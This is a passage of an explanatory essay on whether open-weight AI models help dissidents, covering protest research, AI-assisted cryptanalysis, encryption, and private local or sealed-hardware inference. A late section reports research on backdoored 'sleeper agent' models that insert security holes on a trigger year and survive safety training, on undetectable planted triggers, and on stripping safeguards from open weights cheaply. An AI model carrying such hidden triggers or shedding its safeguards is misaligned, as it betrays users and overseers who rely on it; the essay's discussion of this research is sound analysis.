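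Nobody has repeated the Beijing experiment with chatbots, and the evidence so far is divided. The tool-only students had access to Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter for a year and a half. The researchers could not see what the students read there, but the students did not spend more time on foreign sites when sensitive news broke, and they never started reading foreign newspapers. The people who got around the Instagram block did drift into politics. They had joined social networks, where they saw other people's posts without searching for them. A chatbot mostly responds to questions, which makes it more like a search engine, and the Beijing roommates had trouble because they did not know what to ask.

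Some people do ask chatbots about Chinese politics. Waight and colleagues found 822 Chinese-language prompts mentioning Xi or the Communist Party in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. But the people who wrote them had already found a way to use an American chatbot, so their prompts are weak evidence of what everybody else would ask. Pan, whose Great Wall itinerary the app deleted because it mentioned Mao, said that researchers have no idea how often politics disrupts ordinary conversations like hers. If she had used a downloaded copy of DeepSeek, no app would have deleted the chat, and she would have had her ticket prices along with a sentence or two about Mao. One such sentence wouldn't change anyone's politics, but reading them for years might have some effect.

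A model running locally also can't provide fresh news, which is what brought the students back to the *New York Times*. It has no information more recent than its training data unless the user connects it to the internet or gives it documents. It is better suited to history, which the students also began to explore, spending more time on Wikipedia once they were reading foreign news. The privacy of a local model would have made little difference to those students, who read forbidden news through a service they knew was logging them. Privacy matters far more to the activists and journalists whom the Chinese state tries to intimidate.

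Roberts's most hopeful suggestion to Truex was that AI might do some of the work of the independent organisations that once helped Chinese citizens hold officials to account, most of which China has broken up. It might, for example, search large numbers of government documents for evidence to use in an administrative case against a local government. People in a dispute with local officials already want to know what the documents contain, so they would not need an incentive, such as a quiz, to look.

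## Did social media help protesters win?

The Beijing students who read foreign news lost trust in their government, but they were no more likely to report joining a protest. People who want a government gone still have to decide whether to protest, and that depends heavily on how many others they expect to join them. Shirky's hopes for social media depended more on its effect on this decision than on its ability to spread news. The best evidence supports him on the narrow point that a social network in Russia and mobile phones in Africa brought more people out to protest. But protest movements have succeeded less often since about 2010 than they did before, even though more people than ever are protesting.

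### Ten people in a square

If a protest topples a dictator, everyone who disliked him benefits, including people who stayed at home. But only the marchers risk arrest or worse, so each person has a reason to leave the marching to others. Social scientists call this the collective action problem. The risk to each marcher also falls as the crowd grows, because the police can't arrest everyone.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) built a simple model on this fact. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be acting before she will join. Thresholds are low for brave or angry people and high for people with a lot to lose.

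Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100, but ten people are enough to show how the model works. Suppose their thresholds, meaning the number of protesters each person must see before joining, are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with threshold 0 starts protesting alone. The person with threshold 1 joins, which makes two protesters, enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all ten are protesting. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first person would still protest, but nobody would join, because each of the other nine would need to see at least two protesters.

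If N people are protesting now, the number protesting a moment later is the number of people whose threshold is N or less. The crowd stops growing when these two numbers are equal, which happens at ten in the first crowd and at one in the second. The average threshold is 4.5 in the first crowd and 4.6 in the second, so a pollster who interviewed both would find almost no difference. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a crowd does. For example, a quiet city may be full of people who would march if two or three others went first.

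Real crowds are probably less fragile than this. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) replaced the fixed threshold with a probability, so that people sometimes join early or hang back. With a little of this randomness, a gap in the thresholds mattered much less, because someone eventually joined early and filled it. Chance could even start a protest in a group with too few instigators, and this happened more easily in larger groups.

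A social network can help a crowd form in a few ways. Granovetter's basic model assumes that everyone can see everyone else, but in a large city they can't. An online page where thousands of people say they will attend gives each of them a rough count before anyone has taken a risk. Practical details about the time, the place and the police make attending less dangerous, which lowers people's thresholds for joining. People also care more about what their friends do than about what strangers do. Granovetter described a man who will join a riot once half of a crowd of 100 has joined. If only 48 have joined, he waits. But if he has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of them have joined, and he counts each friend as two strangers, then he perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and joins.

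Friendship can also stop a protest. Granovetter simulated the crowd of 100, in which everyone would otherwise join, with friendships of various strengths. In most versions, the most common result was a single rioter, because the next person due to join might have friends who hadn't joined. We therefore can't tell from theory whether social media helps protesters.

### The founder's classmates

Comparing cities with many social media users to cities with few would not settle the question either, because the two groups probably also differ in income, age and education. In *Social Media and Protest Participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) used the early history of VKontakte (VK), Russia's most popular social network, to get around this problem. Pavel Durov launched VK in October 2006, the year he graduated from St Petersburg State University. He invited students through a university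 forum and approved each account himself. VK opened to the public in November, and the first users' friends and relatives back home signed up sooner than other people. Cities that had happened to send many students to the university in Durov's time therefore got a head start, and they still had more VK users in 2011.

The three economists counted how many students each of 625 cities had sent in Durov's five-year cohort. They adjusted for the number each city had sent a few years earlier or later, because cities that always send many students may have unusual politics. The remaining differences between cities are close to luck, since they depend on whether a city's students happened to overlap with Durov. As a check, the economists tested whether VK use in 2011 predicted protests in the same cities before VK existed, in 1987–1992, 1997–2002 and 2005. It did not, which is reassuring because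 VK could not have caused those protests.

On 4 December 2011, observers and voters reported widespread fraud in favour of the ruling party, United Russia, in a parliamentary election. Protests broke out across Russia, and the economists measured how large they were in each city the following weekend.

Their published figures later needed correcting. A coding mistake had truncated the coordinates of 58 cities, so the economists had adjusted for the wrong distances from those cities to Moscow and St Petersburg. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023) reported in *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”* that the result at first no longer held with the correct distances. The F-statistic, which measures how strongly the classmates predict VK use and which researchers usually want above 10, fell from 11 to 0.7. The economists considered this a technical problem, because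 the two corrected distances were almost perfectly correlated and the method could not separate them. The result returned when they used only one of the distances or the average of the two. They preferred to replace the straight-line distances with driving distances, which raised the statistic to 14.4.

With driving distances, a 10 per cent rise in the number of VK users raised the probability of a protest in a city by about 4.3 percentage points and the number of protesters by about 18 per cent, compared with 4.6 points and 19 per cent in the original paper. These estimates are imprecise, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the first runs from 1.6 to 11.6 points. A plain comparison of cities that ignores the classmates gives an effect on the probability of protest only about an eighth as large. Such comparisons can easily mislead, but a gap this wide is a reason to trust the direction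 of the result more than its size.

### More protest and more support for Putin

VK does not seem to have increased protest by turning people against the government. Vladimir Putin did slightly better in the March 2012 presidential election where VK had more users. In the corrected results, a 10 per cent increase in users raised his vote share by about one percentage point, though the confidence interval only just excludes zero. Enikolopov and colleagues also found that public posts on VK were, on average, not hostile to the regime. In the original paper, people in cities with more VK users were less likely to say, a few weeks before the parliamentary election, that they might protest, but after the correction that difference is too uncertain to rely on.

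Granovetter's model explains how protest and support for the government could rise together. Protest can grow without more people becoming angry, as long as those who are already angry can find one another. Several patterns in the Russian data fit this explanation. VK increased protest more in larger cities, where it is harder to organise a crowd, but its effect on the pro-government vote did not grow with city size. Among larger cities with similar numbers of social media users, those whose users were split between VK and Facebook had fewer protests. The split would have made it harder to plan together, but it should not have kept people uninformed, because news of the fraud circulated on both networks. VK also affected protest only once its use in a city passed a certain level. Of 133 cities that had protests, 87 had VK groups or events set up to organise them, most created within days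 of the election.

Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova acknowledged in a later summary, also called *Social media and protest participation*, that pressure from friends might produce some of the same patterns. They also warned that the protests had surprised the government, and that a government expecting trouble could censor or manipulate the network. Much depended on who owned the network. Russia's security service asked Durov to block opposition groups, and he refused, arguing that his users would leave for Facebook. He lost control of the company in 2014.

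The protesters did not win. Their largest rallies, in December 2011, drew nearly 100,000 people in Moscow. On 6 May 2012, just before Putin's inauguration, a Moscow rally ended in clashes with the police, and within days prosecutors charged more than 30 activists, many of whom faced years in prison. The movement then declined, having achieved nothing tangible.

### Phones and recessions in Africa

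In *Liberation Technology: Mobile Phones and Political Mobilization in Africa*, Manacorda and Tesei (2020) tested a simpler technology over a much larger area. They matched maps of basic 2G phone coverage to news reports of protests across Africa from 1998 to 2012. Phone companies might build masts first in places where people protest anyway, so Manacorda and Tesei used differences in lightning to separate the effect of coverage from the companies' choices. Lightning damages phone equipment, and coverage spread more slowly in places with more of it. Before mobile phones arrived, these places had neither more nor fewer protests than others.

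Phones increased protest only when the economy was doing badly. When a country's growth fell by about four percentage points, protests per person rose 8 to 23 per cent more in areas with full phone coverage than in areas with none, depending on which record of protests the economists used. The effect was larger in cities, in undemocratic countries and where the state controlled the traditional media. Phones helped people act on a grievance they already had, which fits the Russian finding.

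The two studies differ on whether information mattered. Manacorda and Tesei used surveys of individuals to separate the two channels, and attributed about half of the effect to what people learned about the economy and half to coordination. In Russia the economists found no sign that information mattered. This may be because VK's content was fairly favorable to the government, while Africans with a new phone could exchange news about a recession, often in places that had never had landlines. The African data also end in 2012, before most people on the continent had mobile internet and before governments had much practice in countering it.

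### Tahrir Square

Protests in Egypt began on 25 January 2011, a holiday in honour of the police, and drew far more people than expected. Three days later, on what organisers called the Friday of Anger, crowds overwhelmed the security forces and occupied Tahrir Square in central Cairo. President Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

A couple of weeks later, researchers interviewed about 1,000 people who said they had taken part. *Social Media and the Decision to Participate in Political Protest* (Tufekci and Wilson, 2012) reported that most had heard about the protests from someone they knew, through Facebook, by phone or face to face. Half had made and shared pictures or videos of the demonstrations, mainly on Facebook. People who used social media were much more likely to have attended on the first day, even after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

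The first day matters most in Granovetter's model because other people wait to see early protesters before joining. But the researchers surveyed only people who said they had protested, and found many of them by asking participants to recommend others. They could therefore compare early protesters with later ones, but not with people who stayed at home. Any link between Facebook use and protesting early may simply reflect keen activists using Facebook more.

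The government's shutdown of the internet and mobile phones in the middle of the uprising offers a different kind of test. In *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* (2014), Navid Hassanpour argued that the shutdown made the protests worse for Mubarak. People following events from home had to go out to learn what was happening or to find their relatives. The shutdown also angered Egyptians who had taken no interest in politics, and without a central source of news people gathered in their own neighbourhoods, which stretched the police. He found that protests in Cairo became much more dispersed on 28 January.

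Hassanpour's account is plausible, and it resembles what happened when China blocked Instagram. But the government chose that day for the shutdown because organisers had already called a huge protest, timed to follow Friday prayers, so many people would have come out anyway. One shutdown in one country isn't enough to separate the effect of the shutdown from that of the planned protest. If Hassanpour is right, social media helped Egyptians most before the uprising and in its first days, and they could manage without it by the time the government cut it off.

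### What followed

Egypt's protesters removed President Mubarak, but they did not gain power. The army took charge. The Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement with decades of experience running charities and local branches, won the parliamentary elections, and its candidate, Mohamed Morsi, won the presidency in June 2012. The army overthrew him in July 2013 after new mass protests, and killed hundreds of his supporters the following month. Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the general who led the coup, became president in 2014. The young activists who had used the internet to organise the first protests had no party or institution that could compete with the army or the Brotherhood, and many of them went to prison.

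Tunisia did better for a decade. Activists broke a national news blackout by passing reports and videos to mainstream media, and President Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali fled on 14 January 2011. When the transition nearly collapsed in 2013, the national trade union federation and three other civic groups brokered a settlement between the parties, and a democratic constitution followed in 2014. In July 2021 President Kais Saied suspended parliament and began to rule by decree.

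Tufekci drew a general argument from cases like these in her book *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017). Before the internet, organisers had to build an organisation before they could fill a square. For the March on Washington in 1963, they spent months arranging buses, lunches and a sound system, and in the process learned to make decisions together and trust one another. Politicians could judge from the size of the march what else the movement could do. Protesters can now fill a square within days, so a large crowd is no longer evidence of an organisation that can negotiate, settle disputes or change tactics. In the Gezi Park protests in Istanbul in 2013, for example, the occupiers struggled to agree on who could speak for them. Tufekci called the inability to change tactics "tactical freeze".

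Unlike Gladwell, Tufekci accepted that online networks could bring people out for risky protests, but she thought they had made this too easy. Her argument fits Russia, where protesters set up their VK groups within days but could not keep the movement going once the arrests began. It also fits Tunisia's success, since the union federation was much older than the uprising. But Egypt and Tunisia differed in other ways, above all in the political power of their armies. Nobody has measured organisational capacity across many movements as carefully as the economists measured VK use.

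Erica Chenoweth, a Harvard political scientist, keeps a record of campaigns to overthrow governments or win independence. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that about 65 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s and fewer than 34 per cent after 2010. In *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements*, a lecture at Columbia University, Chenoweth (2025) said that the decline had been especially fast over the previous ten years, and that campaigns for smaller reforms, such as higher wages or civil rights, had also failed more often.

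The decline came as organisers moved online, which seems to support Tufekci. But Chenoweth added that armed rebellions were also failing more often than at any time in 125 years, and according to the 2020 article only about 8 per cent had succeeded since 2010. Rebel armies do not fail because they organised on social media and lack a chain of command, so something else must explain at least part of the decline. Chenoweth argues that governments have learned from one another how to defeat their opponents.

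According to Chenoweth, successful movements attract people from all parts of society and win over some of the people the ruler depends on, such as soldiers, civil servants and business owners. In Serbia in 2000, police pretended not to hear orders to fire on demonstrators. Successful movements also make violent repression backfire, and they vary their tactics so that the authorities cannot prepare. Governments now train their forces to expect appeals from protesters, pay or purge wavering insiders, jail selected activists on charges that discredit them instead of shooting into crowds, and encourage quarrels within movements. Digital surveillance and internet shutdowns are part of this response, but much of it would also work against a movement that didn't use digital technology.

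### What could a model do for a movement?

A language model does not connect people to one another, so it can't fill the gap in Granovetter's crowd of ten. But it might do some of the work of an organisation, which Tufekci said the new movements lacked.

Chenoweth approached the idea as a sceptic who claimed to know very little about AI. A research assistant asked ChatGPT, half as a joke, how AI could support democracy movements, and its answer was good enough to start a serious discussion. In December 2024 Chenoweth's group held a workshop with activists, scholars and technologists. The lecture drew on their ideas:

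- mapping who finances and supports a ruler, and where that support might crack;
- drafting publicity, translating, and writing legal petitions that put abuses on the public record;
- spotting unusual activity that might mean somebody is attacking the movement or its members;
- rehearsing a campaign plan to find its weak points before people take risks for it.

One of Chenoweth's examples has already happened. In 2018 a group in Russia trained an algorithm on perhaps millions of hours of footage from polling station cameras to recognize how people normally put a ballot in a box. The algorithm then picked out unusual movements, and the group found hundreds of cases of people stuffing in ballots marked in advance. No group of volunteers could have watched that much video. But the group built its software for that one task, so the case is weak evidence about chatbots. Russians had also found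 plenty of evidence of fraud in 2011, but it did not change the result.

If the organisers of the March on Washington learned to trust one another by arranging the buses, as Tufekci argues, a movement that has AI arrange its buses gets a timetable without building that trust. Chenoweth similarly warned that AI can't replace the messy deliberation that makes movements creative, but hoped it would free activists from routine work and give them more time to deliberate. The effect probably depends on the movement. An established human rights group with five exhausted employees already has people who trust one another but is short of time. A crowd that formed last week on a social network has plenty of people but no agreed way to make decisions, which a model can't provide.

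Chenoweth also worried that activists might type their plans into services whose owners have no commitment to human rights. A movement can avoid this by running an open-weight model locally. Another worry was that an AI coach would learn mostly from the campaigns of the past 125 years, so it might recommend methods that governments have since learned to defeat. This problem would apply to any model, open or closed.

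### Gladstein's case for agents

Alex Gladstein made a bolder argument in the Human Rights Foundation's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders*, published in July 2026. The foundation supports dissidents in authoritarian countries, and until January 2026 its AI programme mainly investigated how dictators used AI. The programme's focus changed when OpenClaw, a free program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, became popular. OpenClaw is an agent, meaning software that uses a language model to carry out tasks over many steps, such as researching a subject, building a website or contacting people. Users can choose which model it runs on, including open-weight models.

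The foundation and a company called Finite set up Agent Camp, an in-person course to teach human rights defenders to use such agents. They also built an app that offers activists either a leading commercial model or one that runs on a rented server, inside a sealed part of the hardware that the server's operator cannot read. The second option is more private, but unlike running a model locally, it leaves the activist dependent on a distant machine and the design of its hardware. Gladstein added that by May 2026 people could run a simple chatbot entirely on an iPhone.

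Gladstein reasons that dictators already have publicists, designers, bankers and investigators, while dissident groups usually have none, so agents should greatly increase a small group's power but add little to a government's. He imagines a Turkish pro-democracy organisation with twenty employees that feeds its meeting transcripts, messages and weekly reports into an "organizational brain". Its director could then get a draft of the annual report within minutes, a task that might once have taken the staff weeks.

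The first half of this reasoning is convincing. A group that can't afford a translator gains more from free translation than a ministry that employs fifty translators. The second half assumes that governments have all the staff they can use, which is doubtful for work such as reading everyone's messages. The organizational brain is also risky in a country where the police raid offices, because it puts the group's discussions in one place. Using a local model would keep those discussions from an AI company, but an officer who seized the computer and could unlock it would still be able to read them.

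Gladstein also claims that the latest open-weight models are all any activist needs to compete on equal terms, and that the newest closed models do not make agents much better. This is believable for donor reports, translation and website design, where the work only has to be good enough and a model a few months behind the best can do it. But some work pits activists against an opponent. If an activist uses a model to check her phone for spyware, it has to keep up with whatever the spyware's developers are using, and a few months' lag could matter a good deal. Gladstein's own app still offers the commercial models alongside the private one, which suggests that some activists want them.

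For now the case rests on testimony from an organisation that builds and promotes the tools. Gladstein's article does not report how many people have attended Agent Camp, what they did afterwards or whether any campaign went better as a result, and the Turkish organisation is hypothetical. Chenoweth's list consists mostly of things that AI could do, and the lecture included a call for a way to find out whether AI tools are helping movements or making things harder for them. If more groups apply to Agent Camp than it can take, the foundation could test this by choosing among them by lottery and, a year later, comparing the groups it admitted with those it turned away. It could count the reports each group published, the legal cases it filed and the members it had arrested by police.

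## Why did encryption favour the weaker side?

The photographs that Iranians put online in 2009 helped the police as well as the protesters. Encryption favours the weaker side because a person with a cheap phone can encrypt a message so well that no government can decrypt it just by adding computers. This makes it an attractive precedent for supporters of open AI models, but encryption relies on a secret key that opponents don't have, and an open model has no such key. The privacy benefit carries over better, since someone who runs a model locally doesn't have to show anyone her questions.

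### The price of one more bit

An encryption program scrambles a message using a key, which is a string of random bits, each either 0 or 1. An eavesdropper can try every possible key until one produces readable text, which cryptographers call a brute-force attack. Each bit added to the key doubles the number of possibilities. AES, the most widely used cipher of this kind, has keys of at least 128 bits, so there are at least 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A government that could test 10¹⁸ keys a second would need more than ten trillion years to try them all.

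If the government bought a thousand times as many computers, it would still need more than ten billion years. In principle, the user could offset the extra computers by adding ten bits to her key, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In practice, she would switch to the 256-bit version of AES, which takes her phone about 40 per cent more computation and multiplies the attacker's work by 2¹²⁸. A rich state therefore gains almost no advantage over a dissident by spending more on this kind of code-breaking.

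AES works only if both people already have the same key. Strangers need public-key encryption, in which anyone can lock a message with a published key but only the holder of a matching private key can unlock it. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* describes RSA, introduced in 1977, as the first practical system of this type available to the public. RSA works because computers can easily multiply two large prime numbers but have difficulty recovering them from the product.

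The user's advantage is smaller with RSA, because attackers have much better methods than trying every key. Each extra bit falls far short of doubling their work, so RSA keys have to be long. The American standards agency NIST treats a 3,072-bit RSA key as roughly equal to a 128-bit AES key. Even so, *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search* (Google DeepMind, 2026) points out that the best conventional factoring method takes time that grows faster than any fixed power of the key's length. Lengthening the key therefore still adds far more work for the attacker than for the user.

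### When the mathematics changes

Nobody has proved that factoring must be hard. Better methods and software can help an attacker more than extra machines, and AI has begun to supply both. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) describes how Stephen Weis used Anthropic's model Claude in September 2026 to adapt existing factoring software for graphics processors. Weis then took ten days to factor an 896-bit RSA number, the largest that anyone has publicly factored.

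In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents had found ways to attack 1,024-bit RSA, an old key length that some systems still use, with less computation. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. The first of the two attacks forges a digital signature, the mathematical mark that proves who issued a document or a piece of software, without recovering the private key. Schneier (2026) noted that the technique dates from 2007 and that another team had just carried it out on a 1,024-bit key using 1,380 core-years, the work one processor core would do in 1,380 years.

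DeepMind's agents repeated the forgery with 391 core-years. In *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, a Russian summary of DeepMind's two papers, Antipov (2026) attributes most of the saving to better code and organisation. The agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code, and the calculation took 3.2 days on up to 300,000 cores. The attacker must also get the signing system to answer about four billion requests, which few real systems would do, and DeepMind used software to simulate such a system. The second paper proposes a way to factor 1,024-bit keys in bulk. After preparation that takes about as much work as breaking one key, each further key would take about a thirtieth as much, but nobody has yet implemented the method.

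Replacing a 1,024-bit key with a longer one protects against both attacks. American security agencies gave a more serious warning on 2 December, saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some encryption now in use. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they are withholding their methods and have not named the algorithms. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a British official who called the discovery new and valid.

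The companies and agencies want everyone to move quickly to "post-quantum" encryption, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. It uses different mathematics, and the new weaknesses do not affect it. But five days before the joint statement, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers consider the attack impractical. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in lattices of this type, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

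These discoveries weaken the claim that money can't buy code-breaking. A state with large data centres and strong models is more likely than a dissident to find a flaw, and it can keep the flaw secret. Once cryptographers publish a replacement, though, the dissident can get it in a free update, and the state has to start again. Signal began adding post-quantum protection in 2023. Such an update can't protect messages that the state recorded earlier in the hope of reading them one day. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* calls this a "store now, decrypt later" attack. American officials say adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages for this purpose.

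### Ways around the cipher

Police usually have easier options than breaking a cipher. They can seize a phone, and its owner has probably locked it with a short passcode instead of a 128-bit key. A six-digit passcode has only a million possible combinations, about as many as a 20-bit key. Apple designs iPhones so that each guess takes about 80 milliseconds, so an officer who gets around the limit on wrong guesses can try every combination in less than a day.

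Spyware copies messages after the phone has decrypted them. The police can also threaten someone until she unlocks her phone, or put an informer in the group chat. An internet provider that can't read the messages may still see when people connect and to which service. These records, called metadata, can reveal an organisation's structure. Tor hides much of this, but an agency that watches traffic entering and leaving the network can sometimes match the two by their timing.

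Most of these methods require the state to spend time and money on each target. A ministry that once read unencrypted messages in bulk now has to choose whom to arrest or follow and whose devices to infect. Encryption therefore gives the most protection to people the state has no special reason to suspect, and the least to a well-known dissident on whom it will spend almost any amount of time and money. Governments have also tried to regain bulk access through laws that restrict encryption.

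### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of requirements for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, was that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows exactly how it works, as long as the key remains secret. An army can replace a stolen key quickly, but replacing every cipher machine and retraining its users takes far longer.

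The designers of a sound cipher can also publish it and invite strangers to attack it. HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, had survived two years of expert review when Claude found a hidden symmetry in its mathematics in July 2026. Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026) reports that this cut the work of recovering a key from HAWK's smallest test version from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, roughly 67 million times fewer. The designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew HAWK from NIST's selection process. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained that neither this attack nor an improved one it reported on a weakened version of AES put any system in everyday use at risk. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks AI has become good at this work at an ideal moment, while so many new schemes are still under review.

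Strangers can check finished tools as well. Signal publishes its protocol, and *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that engineers at Google DeepMind used AI to help produce a mathematical proof of it in November 2026. Tor's developers publish their code with instructions for rebuilding the Tor Browser from it, so any programmer can confirm that the version people download matches the code that others have read. A dissident benefits from these checks without doing them herself, as long as a few competent people do them and report what they find.

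Publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it closely enough to find its flaws. Heartbleed, a flaw in software that protected a large share of the world's websites, sat in public code for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014. But once they found it, they could point to the faulty lines, and anyone could confirm that the correction worked.

### An open model has no key

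Kerckhoffs separated a cipher's design, which everyone may know, from its key, which only the user knows. Open-weight models have no equivalent of the key, so a dissident has no secret that makes her copy work better than the government's.

Someone with more computing power can also do more with the same weights. Suppose a model on a laptop takes ten seconds to read and classify a message. It would need almost four months to get through a million messages, while a ministry with a thousand such machines would finish in under three hours. With a cipher, the laptop's owner could offset those extra machines by making the key ten bits longer, but no change to her copy of the model would do the same. The gap was wider in the attack on RSA signatures, where an eight-core laptop running DeepMind's code would need about 49 years to produce the forgery that a large data centre completed in 3.2 days.

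The best reply is that extra computing power soon stops helping with many tasks. A lawyer who needs one clear appeal gains little from a thousand copies of the model drafting it at once. The reply is weaker for mass surveillance and for finding flaws in software, where extra machines keep helping.

Safeguards don't satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle either, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to drop them. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) mentions a version of Meta's Llama that users had stripped of all its safeguards, and says a determined person can remove such protections for less than $200. Having a copy of a model lets someone use everything it can do, unlike having a copy of a good cipher, which doesn't let them read other people's messages.

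A supporter of open models could answer that closed models fail the same test, because their safeguards depend on keeping the weights secret. This is partly true, as the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model showed. A company can't replace leaked weights the way an army can replace a stolen key. But until the weights leak, the company can watch for misuse and close accounts.

### Can outsiders check a file of numbers?

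When Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models would be safer than closed ones, he compared them to Linux, the free operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Programmers say that bugs are easy to find and fix when enough people can read the code. Nobel and colleagues accept part of the comparison, because outsiders can test an open model for bias or dangerous answers, publish what they find and adapt the model to their own needs. But Meta did not release Llama's training data, and Nobel and colleagues argue that several benefits of open-source software are lost without it.

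Outsiders can contribute improvements to open-source software. Intel and AMD, for example, write the parts of Linux that support their own chips, and every Linux user gets the result. An outsider can't responsibly send Meta a correction to some of Llama's weights, because nobody can predict what else the change would affect. Outsiders also have trouble tracing the cause of a model's faults, whereas with ordinary code they can often find the instructions responsible. Some language models overuse the word "delve", perhaps because their training text included a lot of formal Nigerian English, but outsiders can't confirm this without seeing that text.

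Another lost benefit is the fork, an independent project that starts from somebody else's code. Apple built the foundation of its operating systems this way. Nobel and colleagues argue that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3, because retraining a model from scratch or changing its basic structure requires the original data.

Events since 2024 have weakened this objection. DeepSeek used answers from its R1 model to train versions of Llama that were better at reasoning, without needing Meta's training data. Other companies trained open-weight models from scratch, so users are not stuck with one supplier even if they can't make a true fork. A few developers, such as the Allen Institute for AI with its OLMo models, publish their training data, although these models have generally been weaker than the best open-weight ones. A dissident can therefore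 choose among models and use other people's repairs, though she still depends on developers for new models.

Hidden behaviour is harder to find in an AI model than in a messaging app. A programmer who suspects an app of copying keys to the police can search its code for the instructions that would do it. A model's weights are billions of unlabelled numbers, and researchers can so far explain only parts of what they do. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic described models they had trained to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who did not give the year as 2024 would have missed it.

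In 2022, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that digital signatures can be used to plant a hidden trigger in a model so that no practical amount of testing would find an input that sets it off. This result applies to someone who can only query the model and study its answers. For some simple types of model, they showed that the trigger can stay hidden even from someone who examines the weights, but they did not prove this for large language models.

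Open weights still give outsiders more to examine than a closed service does. Researchers can study what happens inside the model as it answers, and they can repeat a test on exactly the same file years later, while a company can alter a closed model overnight. The damage that hidden behaviour can do also depends on how people use the model. A file of weights can't send data by itself. The program that runs it controls whether the model can use the internet, and programmers can read that program if its developers publish the code. If someone uses a model with a hidden trigger only to translate leaflets on a disconnected laptop, it might produce bad translations, but it couldn't report her to the police. The risk is much greater if she lets it write security software or runs it as an agent with access to her email.

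### Keeping questions private

A model that runs locally offers one protection similar to encryption's. Once a user has downloaded it, her questions never leave her laptop, so the model's maker can't hand them to a government or lose them in a data breach. A state that records internet traffic to decrypt later won't capture them either, so she doesn't have to trust a cipher, and a richer opponent can't read them by buying more computers.

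Running a model locally has much the same limits as using an encrypted phone. Police can seize the computer or infect it with spyware, and many apps save past conversations. The Human Rights Foundation's guide for activists, *AI for Individual Rights*, adds that models small enough for a personal device are less capable than the best closed ones, though good enough for many tasks. It lists several apps for running models locally and warns that one of them, Locally AI, does not publish its code, so users can't verify its privacy promises.

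Activists who need a stronger model can send their questions to a closed one through a proxy, which mixes them with other people's questions. The model's developer then can't easily tell who asked what, but it still receives the text, and a question about a particular prisoner's court date may identify the person who asked it.

### Sealed hardware in the cloud

A trusted execution environment offers more protection. This sealed area of a processor encrypts a program and its data in memory, so the company operating the server can't read them. HRF recommends Maple AI and Tinfoil, which offer encrypted conversations with open-weight models, and Gladstein's app uses sealed hardware in a similar way. Such services need open weights because a company can't run another developer's model on its own servers without a copy of it.

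The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the server loads the model, the chip calculates a short fingerprint of the software inside the sealed area and signs it with that key. The user's app checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches the software the service has published. If both checks pass, the app encrypts the user's question so that only the program in the sealed area can decrypt it. The program encrypts the answer before sending it back.

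The user no longer has to trust the operator's promise not to look at her questions, but she has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which designed the seal and vouches for the keys. Someone competent must also check the published software, because the chip will sign the fingerprint of any program, including one that leaks her questions. The operator can still see when she connects and roughly how much she sends, and it can cut off her access. Tor spreads trust among relays so that no single relay can identify both her and the site she is visiting, whereas sealed hardware concentrates trust in a few large chip companies.

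| How she uses the model | Who could read her questions | What she has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, directly | The maker, and governments that can compel it | The maker's policies and the laws it must obey |
| Closed model, through a proxy | The maker, and often the proxy | That neither the proxy's records nor her own words identify her |
| Open-weight model in sealed hardware | Nobody else, if the seal holds | The chipmaker, the published software and whoever guards the server |
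| Open-weight model run locally | Anyone who seizes or infects her device | Her own device and the program that runs the model |

The seal can also fail. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company described an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted secret keys from sealed areas on Intel and AMD chips. An operator with such keys could make an unprotected server pass the app's checks. The manufacturers replied that they don't claim to protect against people who can physically tamper with a machine, but the operator can do that, and so can police who raid the building. An activist might reasonably accept this risk when drafting a grant application, but for the names of her sources she would do better to follow HRF's strictest advice and use a local model on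 a computer that isn't connected to the internet.

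## Could governments stop the release?

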